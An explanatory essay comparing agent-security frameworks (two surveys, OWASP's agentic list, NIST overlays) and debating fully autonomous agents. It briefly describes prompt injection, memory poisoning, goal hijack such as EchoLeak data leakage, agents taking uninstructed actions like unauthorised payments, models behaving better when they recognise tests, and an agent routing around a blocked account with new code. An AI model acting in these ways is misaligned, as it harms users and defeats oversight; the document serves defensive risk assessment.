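Two surveys of agent security differ on where an assistant's known risks belong. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo et al., 2025) describes five levels, from scripted tools to fully autonomous agents. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) uses three: the thinker, which reasons and remembers; the doer, which uses tools; and the society, in which agents work together.

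| Risk | June 2025 survey | March 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Level 2 of 5 | Level 1 of 3 |
| Memory poisoning | Level 3 of 5 | Level 1 of 3 |
| Tool misuse | Level 3 of 5 | Level 2 of 3 |
| Spread between agents | No level of its own | Level 3 of 3 |

The later survey fits the evidence on memory better, because ordinary assistants store false memories even when they only answer questions. Su and colleagues also compare traditional AI, standalone language models and agents on six points, including memory and control of resources. Their standalone model has no memory or outside access, while their agent has both and pursues its own goals. The office assistant fits neither description, since it has memory and tools but waits for the employee.

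Zhang and colleagues criticise the earlier survey for concentrating on single agents and treating groups of agents as an extension of them. They follow one error through their three levels, from a false statement to the wrong operation it causes, and then to misinformation that spreads through many agents. They argue that threats to a group can't be calculated by adding up the risks of its members, and the example with 20 contacts supports this.

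Both surveys define their levels mainly by what the system can do, so moving up a level adds tools, memory or other agents as well as independence. Neither survey therefore isolates the effect of human approval, and both are more useful as checklists of what to test than as a scale for comparing assistants with more autonomous systems.

### OWASP's two lists

OWASP publishes one list of risks for language-model applications and another for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced the agent list in December 2025 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explaining that the project already covered excessive agency but needed more depth. OWASP maps its 2026 language-model list to the agent list. The table pairs entries more loosely, by subject, and uses SC Media's summary of the 2026 entries.

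| Agent list, December 2025 | Closest entry in the 2026 language-model list |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Prompt injection |
| 2. Tool misuse | Excessive agency |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Excessive agency |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain risks |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Improper output handling |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses |
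| 7. Insecure communication between agents | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | None |
| 9. Exploitation of human trust in agents | Misinformation, in part |
| 10. Rogue agents | Excessive agency, in part |

Most entries on the agent list therefore have a counterpart that a company can already measure in a human-assisted assistant. The clear exceptions are the two that involve several agents or linked automatic processes. The agent list also splits excessive agency into narrower entries. Under the broader entry, an agent with the wrong tool and an agent with a stolen credential might count as the same problem, although they need different defences.

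The agent list is a poor guide to which risks come from autonomy, because some of its examples come from supervised products. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate goal hijack with EchoLeak, in which Copilot leaked data while answering an employee's question. The ninth entry even requires a person, because it covers polished explanations that persuade someone to approve a harmful action.

Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* describes a useful counterpart to least privilege called "least agency", under which an agent should have only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. A company considering an exception to this rule can compare the more autonomous system with an assistant and weigh the added harm of one more freedom against the work it saves.

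### NIST's control overlays

NIST plans to treat assistants and agents as separate cases in its security guidance. Its control overlays will adapt SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that many organisations already use, to different kinds of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists five cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The project's name changed on 20 October 2026 because an executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name doesn't mean that the project covers a different kind of system.

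NIST has not yet published the overlays for assistants and agents, even as drafts. It originally aimed to publish its first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued only an annotated outline for predictive AI, in which it postponed the first drafts to between April and June 2026 (NIST, 2026). The project's page, as updated in October, lists nothing newer. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. The last volume will cover both single agents and groups of agents, following those for generative AI and developers.

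The office assistant could fall under more than one overlay. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* defines agent systems by their ability to make decisions and act "with limited human supervision", which seems to exclude an assistant that waits for approval. But ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's concept paper gives an enterprise copilot that creates calendar entries as an example of an agent. NIST allows organisations to combine overlays, so a company could apply the assistant controls while the product only answers questions and add the agent controls when it starts to act.

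The outline for predictive AI already includes least privilege, which it applies to services, models and data pipelines as well as to users.

### Four objections

A comparison built from known attacks will miss harm that no attacker causes. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for handling incidents in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's rules. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the agencies exclude actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, because an adversary instructed them. Unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders can both count as uninstructed actions. Runs without an attack should catch some of this behaviour, but a ten-minute test won't show what an agent does on the third day of a task. The measured difference is therefore an estimate for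 the tested attacks and tasks, and the total added risk could be much higher.

Autonomy and access can also vary separately, so an agent with narrow access may be safer than an assistant with wide access. In the invented figures, the unsupervised agent with a narrow account costs £2,000 a month, half as much as the supervised assistant with wide access. A company that made both changes at once might conclude that removing supervision had made the system safer. But the supervised assistant would cost only £160 with the same narrow account. The company can separate the two effects by testing wide and narrow access, each with more and less autonomy. It should also check that the narrow account still allows the work, since an agent that can open only one supplier's folder can't compare suppliers.

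The human catch rate is a weaker part of the baseline because researchers have measured it in only a few settings. Anthropic's test gives a multiplier of 1.20 for removing approval early in a session and 1.05 later. The share of hidden defects that people missed in *Looks Fine to Me* would give 1.65. Neither study involved approving office email. A company could measure its own catch rate by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests among its employees' prompts, but employees who know about the test may pay more attention than usual. Reporting a range would be safer than reporting a single multiplier.

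Products also change faster than anyone can assess them. While NIST's first draft was falling behind schedule, Microsoft announced a version of Copilot that keeps working in the background. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Under its proposal, a new tool or a different environment can invalidate the certificate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends triggers for a new evaluation, because a comparison made at release doesn't establish how much harm a model may cause later.

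The four factors can reduce the work of these repeat tests. A new model mainly affects p, a new tool or credential affects h, a change to the approval rules affects u, and a new schedule affects n. The company can start with the factor that changed, although a new tool may also give the model new ways to be fooled. According to the same framework, advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the tests will underestimate p for both versions. The ratio between the two estimates would still be right if the effect were equal in both versions, but the company cannot assume that it is.

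### Should developers refuse to build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers believe developers should not build fully autonomous systems, whatever the measurement results. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks increase as users give up control, and they found no clear benefit from giving up all of it. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews had rushed to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and discovered the mistake.

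Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, put more weight on a system's goals. They distinguish systems that achieve set objectives, systems that adapt to their surroundings and systems that develop their own objectives. They oppose the last kind when it lacks responsible human oversight, because it could replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity. They also reject a temporary ban, since several of their arguments don't depend on the current state of technology.

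Critics of a general ban can reply that risk depends on the task and the agent's access. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* says that the risks of its highest level of autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. It adds that users can make the result worse when the information is too complex for them to understand. NIST's recent guidance on agent identity also ties controls to risk. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) reports that organisations should apply the principles based on the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use.

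Part of the dispute comes from different definitions of a fully autonomous agent. Mitchell and colleagues define it as one that writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints, while Adewumi and colleagues define it as one that sets its own objectives. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines it as one that gives its user no control except an off-switch. An agent that sorts the inbox every night with three fixed tools and takes no input from anyone would be fully autonomous only under the last definition.

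The main disagreement is about whether limits on access will hold. Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers can contain security failures in systems below full autonomy, for example by blocking communication with third parties. But they worry that an agent able to create and run new code could cause breaches its developers did not foresee. A company therefore can't treat h in the harm model as fixed. If the mail server blocks all mail from the agent's account, the agent can't change that rule with new code, but it might find another account that is allowed to send.

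The 1980 alarm is stronger evidence for independent checks than for human approval alone. The people who caught the error could compare other warning systems, whereas an employee who approves an email often sees only what the assistant shows them. For an office agent, a company can limit access, measure the remaining risk and decide whether the saved work is worth that risk. Developers can't test a system that could start a war thoroughly enough to make the same decision. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million alarms, they would need about 3 million realistic tests without a failure, and even one failure in a million alarms might be too many.
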